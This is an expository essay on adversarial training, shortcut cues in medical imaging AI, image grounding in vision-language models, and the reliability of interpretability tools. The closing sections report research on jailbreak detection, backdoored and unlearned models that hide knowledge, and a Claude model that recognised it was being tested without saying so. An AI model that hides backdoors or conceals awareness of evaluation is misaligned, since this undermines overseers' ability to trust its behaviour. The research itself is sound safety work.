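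Adversarial training chooses the weights that make the worst case as good as possible on average:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

This is a min-max problem, because the attacker raises the loss and training lowers it. In practice, each training step works as follows:

1. Add a small random change to the image.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each colour value, and move every value a fixed amount, such as 2, in the direction that raises the loss.
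3. Cut back any total change that exceeds the limit. If a value has already risen by 7 and the next move would make it 9, it stays at 8.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times on CIFAR-10, and then update the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

The extra steps make training take about nine times as much compute, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

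Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. An image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. A stronger attack might still succeed, so the result is an upper limit on true robustness, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out. The best results are:

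| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to networks that have already had adversarial training. Before each non-linear function, the step replaces a feature's value with the feature's average if the two are close, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. The two MeanSparse results come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust networks. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so it contains no evidence of later progress.

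Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on clean images. The best ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Some of their lead over robust networks comes from better architectures, but robust ImageNet networks still average 8.5 points lower on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design. The 2019 relabelling experiment suggests that this is partly because a network loses useful information when it stops using non-robust features.

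In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. Their method, AdvXL, used small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then full-size images and stronger attacks at the end. This raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 71.0%. The variety of images also contributed. When they replaced ImageNet's 1.3 million images with a collection of 13 million and kept the amount of training the same, a mid-sized network's robust accuracy under a simpler attack rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. A larger network beat the mid-sized one by only 0.2 points when both trained on ImageNet, but by 2.2 points when both trained for longer on the larger collection.

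### A limit near 90 percent

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far scale could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images from several generators, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. If the artificial images were as good as real ones, the formula would be

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants to estimate. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but not E. B and E are both larger with poorer artificial images. The fit led to more efficient training and to the 73.7% in the table, three points above the previous record.

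It also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however large the networks and data sets became. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced AI chips of the time. Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off on ImageNet, but their accuracy was far below any such limit.

To find out what caused the limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified these altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. For example, one attack on a picture of a horse produced an image that people no longer called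 a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

If people could classify every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the altered test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit. The agreement is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence, because the prediction extrapolates far beyond any network trained so far and the human figure depends on which images this particular network failed on. In the study, the three people also misclassified more than a tenth of the same photographs before the attack, so some of their errors came from the pictures being tiny and unclear. Still, some "failures" on this benchmark are reasonable answers to images whose content has changed, so a score of 100% would not be desirable.

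### Whether robust networks see more as people do

The images that misled both the network and people suggest that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. An attack on an ordinary network usually looks like faint noise, but fooling a robust one sometimes requires adding part of another animal to the image. Feather and colleagues' metamers also support this, since people recognized those from adversarially trained networks more often than those from ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites further studies in which images designed to control robust networks also influenced people's judgements and the activity of monkeys' visual brain areas. In an earlier experiment on small images, when robust and ordinary networks gave different answers, people tended to agree with the robust ones.

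Reznik and colleagues then made robust networks disagree with each other. They took an image generator and searched for inputs that minimized

−log p_1(A | x) − log p_2(B | x)

Here p_1(A | x) is the probability that the first network assigns to class A for image x, and p_2(B | x) is the probability that the second network assigns to class B. One network might confidently classify the resulting image as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels for 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

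Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the images designed to test it, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because each test compared two networks and each human answer matched exactly one of them, so the informative result is that no network scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where one network did share people's judgements, that network scored more than 85%. But four networks that were each close to human judgement, with different small errors, could also have scored 50%, because the test images were selected to expose exactly those errors.

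Results for 17 other robust networks are more informative, since nobody had designed the images against them. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Larger or more robust networks did not tend to agree with participants more often. Since all the networks were robust, the experiment doesn't measure how much adversarial training helped. Together with the earlier findings, it suggests that such training brings networks closer to people but leaves a wide gap.

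Salvatore and colleagues looked at the gap from another side, by asking how many different images a network accepts as a cat. They started from random noise, changed it until the network was at least 90% confident, and repeated this many times. They then measured how many directions the resulting images varied along:

d = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Each λ_i is the amount of variation along one direction, so equal variation along ten directions gives d = 10. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, whose images consist of 3,072 numbers, d was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. CLIP accepted a similarly large range of images, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a meaningless string of letters. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have a lower d, but even the most robust accepted far more images than people would.

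The contrast between 3,060 and 10 is somewhat unfair because people can recognize a cat in a photograph with a little noise on every pixel, so the images they accept also vary in far more directions than clean photographs do. But unlike people, these networks also classify some pure noise as cats.

None of these experiments tests whether the neurons of robust networks are easier to read, and more human-like responses don't show that they are.

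### From known changes to unknown ones

Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to another. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL only against attacks that limit the change to each colour value, then tested it against attacks that limit the total size of the change, which allows large changes in a few places. Robust accuracy was 70.4% under one measure of total size, almost the same as for the training attacks, and 46.7% under another. Both results were about 13 points better than the previous best, so scale had improved resistance to attacks that training didn't include. But the gap between the two results was not predictable from the original score. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) also notes that robustness to artificial changes doesn't necessarily bring robustness to natural ones.

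A test score supports predictions only about images collected or altered in the same way as the test images. The large vision transformer scored 99.8% on clean photographs, and with a few thousand of them the sampling error would be about a tenth of a percentage point. Yet its accuracy fell to 24.6% on Stickers, because those images came from a different source, and sampling error measures only chance variation within one source. Adding tests covers more kinds of change but provides no sample of the kinds left untested. Researchers cannot test every kind either, because "every possible corruption" has no formal definition, according to the 2022 work.

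Adversarial training avoids this difficulty by defining exactly which changes are allowed. But even a proof that a network withstands all of those changes wouldn't cover any others. For example, a sticker on a road sign covers a small area but can change the colour values there by 100 or more, far more than a limit of 8 would allow.

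## What deployed systems have shown

Medicine offers the best evidence of how learned features behave in real use, because hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and procedures, and doctors can check many of a network's answers. Researchers usually test a network by external validation, which uses data from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Most of the evidence comes from stored images, but one large trial tested a system in routine breast screening.

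### A network that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.815 on the 3,807 from Indiana.

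One reason was that the hospital itself was a clue. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, had an AUC of 0.861. Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces this figure. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH, so the rule ranks about 73% of pairs correctly. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and such ties count as half:

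AUC ≈ 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86

A second network, trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards without error. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers.

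This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
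| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more accurately the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The original result of 0.815 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885.

### COVID-19 and the limits of external validation

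In 2020, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections separated the two classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain.

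To find out which cues the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. When they swapped the markers for left and right between a positive and a negative X-ray, each prediction shifted towards the other class. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the collections. The data also contained real signs of disease. When they trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive, those networks changed the lungs as well as the markers.

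The Spanish data had the same difference in patients' positions. A network that relied on it could therefore keep part of its accuracy there, and external validation would not expose the shortcut. A good external result shows that a network's cues still work at the new hospital, whether or not they have anything to do with the disease.

Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in one widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three curated by medical professionals. The curated collections may still contain other cues, such as positioning.

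### Equal test scores, different networks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on new data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. Engineers cannot use the test score to choose among these networks, so which one they get depends on chance. Training data that reward a shortcut cause a different problem, because every network trained on them should fail in roughly the same way.

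D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network from one set of weights pretrained on a much bigger dataset, changing only the random choices in the final training stage. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation across copies.

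| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.5 |

If the results follow a bell curve, about 95% of the ResNet-50s lie within two standard deviations of the average, a range of 75.7% to 76.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs but 14.9% to 24.5% on pixelated ones. Two networks with nearly the same standard score can therefore differ by almost ten points on pixelated images. Picking the copy with the best standard score wouldn't help much, because that score was only weakly related to accuracy on the damaged images. The larger network was more accurate throughout, but its copies also differed from one another.

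D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical system designed for real use. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting weights for the final training stage. The networks' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, which makes the results noisier, but the extra variation was still unlikely to be chance in a statistical test that allowed for this (p = 0.007).

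### Hospital signatures in newer models

Pathology now relies on foundation models, large networks trained on enormous, varied collections of unlabelled tissue images and then adapted to particular diagnoses. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out that this training captures any differences in the data, including those between hospitals' stains and scanners. They tested 20 models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them.

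According to BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the study, simple classifiers could use the models' features to identify which hospital an image came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a system labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the system associated with healthy samples. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that in nine of ten models, the similarity between images' representations depended more on the hospital than on the type of cancer. This is poor evidence that representations become more abstract, since an abstract representation of a tumour should leave out the hospital's stain and scanner.

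A network can represent which hospital a slide came from without using that information to make a diagnosis. To test whether it affects the diagnosis, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, controlled how closely diagnosis was tied to hospital in the training data, as measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect match. With equal numbers of malignant and benign slides, V is 0.5 if 75% of the malignant slides and 25% of the benign ones come from hospital A. V was always 0 in the test slides.

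As V rose in the training data, test accuracy fell across the six models and four collections of slides, so the hospital a slide came from influenced the models' diagnoses. A standard correction, which removes each hospital's typical shift in the features, made overall results worse in 34 of 48 set-ups. The experiment shows that these failures can occur but doesn't establish how often, because it used only two hospitals per task and made the associations artificially strong.

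Other remedies have worked better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every model it tested improved on an index of how strongly features reflect biology rather than the hospital. One model's score rose from 0.470 to 0.836. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that several foundation models performed fairly well with new stains and scanners when diagnosing soft-tissue tumours, particularly if training included a few slides with different staining. Both remedies require knowing which kind of variation to expect.

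### Taking the image away

Unlike earlier image classifiers, vision-language models can take a shortcut by answering from the question and ignoring the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, and often described details of images that didn't exist. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

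Some of these benchmarks evidently contain many questions that don't require an image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed did require one. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would have given 20%. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical questions, and the accuracy of four models fell by 2.4 to 27.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

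But a model that can guess well without an image may still use one when it has it. Swapping the image is a better test. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. They then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. In one version, the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. For questions a system had first answered correctly, they calculated

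image use = (% of answers that change when they should) − (% that change when they shouldn't)

A system that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows the finding scores 100. Gemma-4-26B scored about 31, changing 53.6% of its answers when it should have and about 22% when it shouldn't have. Four of the eight systems clearly used the image, with scores between 23 and 42, but they still kept about half of the answers that the new X-ray made wrong. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

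### Erasing only the lesion

Swapping a whole X-ray changes the patient as well as the finding. In November 2026, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, published a more precise test that included recent commercial models. They used an image-editing network to replace the lesion in each of 219 medical images with plausible tissue. In a control version, they left the lesion alone and edited an area of the same shape elsewhere. The measure is

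evidence sensitivity gap = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | control edit)

P is the share of images for which the model denied the finding or declined to decide. A model scores 0 if it always gives the same answer or reacts only to signs of editing.

| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Still reports the erased lesion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
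| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 0.758 |

Nine commercial models reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the lesions erased from the images. None reported a finding when shown a blank grey rectangle, so something else in the picture, perhaps the surrounding tissue or a medical instrument, led to these answers, not the question alone.

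The editing sometimes failed, which is part of the explanation. Two specialists examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. But the commercial models reported the finding 43.3% of the time on the other 20. The 95% confidence interval is wide because there were so few images, from 31.7% to 56.1%, but even 31.7% is a serious error rate.

Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. Its rate of false reports stayed low on 316 cases from collections it had not seen, but it was right about only 47.6% of the images with lesions, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. The training also brought no improvement on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp, where the gap was 0.243 both before and after training.

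When Gurram and colleagues then added unedited images to the training data, the new model's gap on unedited pairs from a hospital not used in training was 0.612. But it reported 22.0% of the erased lesions in the external edited images, up from 8.3%. Training helped most with the kind of change included in the training data, as it did with the artificial distortions in LAION-C.

### A randomized trial of breast screening

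Tests on stored images can't show how a system affects patients when doctors work with it. The strongest evidence on this comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the trial's design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

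The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues define these as breast cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) the other results:

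| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening did not lead to meaningfully more interval cancers, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but this difference was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI support and 93 without. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two counts of this size by about √(82 + 93), or 13, which is more than the observed difference of 11.

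The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Based on the table, screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, a difference of about 80, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and others might never have caused symptoms. The trial therefore shows that the system helps radiologists find more cancers without more false alarms, but not yet how many women benefit from the earlier diagnosis.

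Nobody had to understand the network to obtain these results. Random assignment made the two groups alike except for chance differences, so the trial measured the effect of the whole procedure, whatever cues the network used. If the network had relied on cues that often failed in these clinics, the AI group should have had more missed cancers or false alarms. Doctors accept the same kind of evidence for drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand. Sensitivity was also higher with AI among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read (71.1%, compared with 60% without AI).

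However, the result reflects the whole screening procedure, not just the network, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could correct the network's mistakes. It also doesn't show that the system would work as well with other scanners, in populations with different rates of cancer, or in countries where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Zech and colleagues' network also did well until it was tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

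Retraining the mammography network raises the same problem, because the new version could match the old one's test score and still behave differently in some clinics. The ten eye-disease networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet they behaved differently on an unfamiliar camera. A hospital can detect a large drop in accuracy with a few thousand stored mammograms. A change in the rate of interval cancers is much harder to detect, because at 1.55 per 1,000 women, a clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect only about 16 and would have to wait up to two years to count them all.

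## Whether explanations of a network can vouch for it

The Swedish breast-screening trial gave doctors grounds to trust a network without explaining how it works, but only for clinics and patients like those in the trial. An explanation could in principle extend that trust to new conditions. If engineers knew which cues a network uses and how it combines them, they could work out how it would behave with an untested scanner. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network in roughly this way, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

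Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of explaining a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right. Neurons and features get their names in the second step, but grounds for trust have to come from the tests in the third, and several popular methods have done badly on those tests.

### Explanations that fail simple controls

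A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered for a network's answer. A doctor might use one to check that a network relied on the lungs and not on a metal marker beside the patient. The simplest kind shows how much the score S for a class would change if each pixel x_i changed slightly:

map_i = ∂S/∂x_i

For a tiny network that computes S = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, the saliency map is (w_1, w_2), which depends entirely on the weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps from more elaborate methods also depend on the weights. They replaced an ImageNet network's learned weights with random ones, block by block from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. A network with random weights recognizes nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should look very different afterwards.

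| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The formula above | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Gradient for the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up over faded copies of the image, then multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
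| Guided Backprop | Gradient with negative values set to zero on the way back | No change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | No change |

The two methods that multiply by the pixel's value partly copy the image. If an image shows a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their products are 0 whatever the weights are. The digit's pixels get random values, but the digit is still visible if the map shows only the size of those values and not their sign. The maps from Guided Backprop resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no training data and no network.

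Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of their training examples but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backprop's map for such a network still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and someone who saw only the map could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation. The control is to repeat the method on a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels and see whether the map changes.

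*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of this control depends on the images. When a picture contains one object, a drawing of its edges looks much like a correct explanation. The paper's experiments instead used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop passed on tasks like these. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the answer and differed from those of a random network. A fairer control is therefore a task for which researchers know the correct explanation in advance, but nobody has a correct map to compare with for a real chest X-ray.

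Feature visualizations can also misrepresent how a network processes photographs. To see what a neuron responds to, researchers often start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron is as active as possible. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) demonstrates that someone who can edit a network can make these pictures show anything without changing how the network processes ordinary photographs. This is possible because the pictures look so unlike photographs that part of the network can separate the two, and a neuron can then follow a different rule for each. Unedited networks also process visualizations very differently from photographs. To test a visualization, researchers can check whether it activates the same parts of the network on its way to the neuron as photographs do.

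Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, can produce readable features even from an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated it. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model, and differed clearly only in smaller models.

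In another version, every token received a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network normally gives a word a similar vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature for "bank", and the description "responds to the word bank" is both readable and correct. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

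H = −Σ p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. H is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and grows as the activation spreads. In trained models H rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it stayed low. This fits the idea that later layers are more abstract, but a high H doesn't prove abstraction, since the version with new vectors for every token had a high H throughout. As with saliency maps, a readability score for an SAE means little without a random network's score for comparison. Interventions such as swapping Texas for California are harder for a random network to imitate, because it has no correct answers to change.

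SAE dictionaries also vary with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. SAEs that used the older penalty on active features agreed more than those that kept only the k most active features. If an auditor searches a dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds none, a different seed might still have produced one. The auditor can check for this by training several SAEs with different seeds and seeing which findings recur.

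Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. They aren't simply noise, though, because in artificial data with known features, SAEs could find the right group of directions every time but divide it up differently. These results are reassuring for ordinary text but less so for an audit, because a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) may also depend on a rare string of characters.

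### SAEs, probes and neurons on practical tasks

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAEs to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. They could measure success at this task without judging whether any feature is readable. The training data combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply, and some harmless ones were only instructions to count the words in an alarming text. The final test used different collections, jailbreaks and harmless instructions.

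The researchers compared two kinds of detector. For a vector of activations h, a linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. An SAE probe replaces h with the activations f_i of a small set K of SAE features:

score = Σ w_i f_i + b, for i in K

Smith and colleagues expected the SAE probe to do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe can use every number in h, so it can pick up accidental differences between the collections, whereas a few readable features should capture what makes a request harmful.

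Instead, the linear probe generalized better, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When a linear probe used an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

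These results don't show why SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAEs may have missed the right ones. Smith and colleagues also point out that SAEs had helped the competing method. When they looked at the SAE features early on, they found that only the harmless collection contained questions. A detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks, a shortcut much like the hospital markers in the chest X-rays. The researchers removed several such cues before the comparison.

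But SAEs may not be necessary even for that. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes tests on many other detection tasks, where SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset but brought no consistent gain when added to other methods. Simple alternatives were about as good at finding accidental cues. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong competitor. To count as useful, an explanation method should therefore have to beat the best simple alternative, and researchers should put as much effort into that alternative as into their own method.

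Smith and colleagues also warn against averaging readability over all features. Suppose a dictionary has 99,000 readable features, each active on one token in a million, and 1,000 unreadable features, each active on one token in ten. Then 99% of its features are readable, but a typical token activates about 100 unreadable features, and only about one token in ten activates a readable one. Weighting each feature by how often it is active avoids this mistake.

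Probes need labelled examples of whatever they detect, and SAEs need a trained dictionary, but neurons can be used without either. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could do similar work. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron, an automatic description of it and an estimate of what it adds to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice when labels are available, and neurons are more useful for a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of.

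Shone and Dunlap also used neurons for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Each neuron already adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, so researchers can add that vector themselves. These vectors worked about as well as vectors found by training.

Steering experiments need a comparison with random directions, because a large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from Anthropic's published questions for detecting such models worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering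 does to a model's written answers. A steering result is convincing only if random directions don't have the same effect and the model can still write normally.

### Investigations with partial tools

The strongest results for examining a model's internals come from cases where its behaviour is misleading. Shone and Dunlap studied public models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Although the models answered fewer test questions correctly, analysis of their neurons indicated that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, through mechanisms similar to backdoors. If so, a low test score is poor evidence of safety, because another prompt might bring the knowledge back.

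Shone and Dunlap also compared every neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor, some had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and some had picked up a trait from another model's output, even though the output didn't mention that trait. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and it often pointed to neurons that already had a related function before finetuning. It can't expose a flaw that the original already had, so it needs a trustworthy original.

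*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words. One copy of a language model turns a vector of activations into text, a second copy turns the text back into a vector, and training rewards the pair when the new vector matches the old one. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some tests, the texts indicated that the model had recognized it was being tested, though it did not say so.

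The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so a text could contain false statements that still help the second copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

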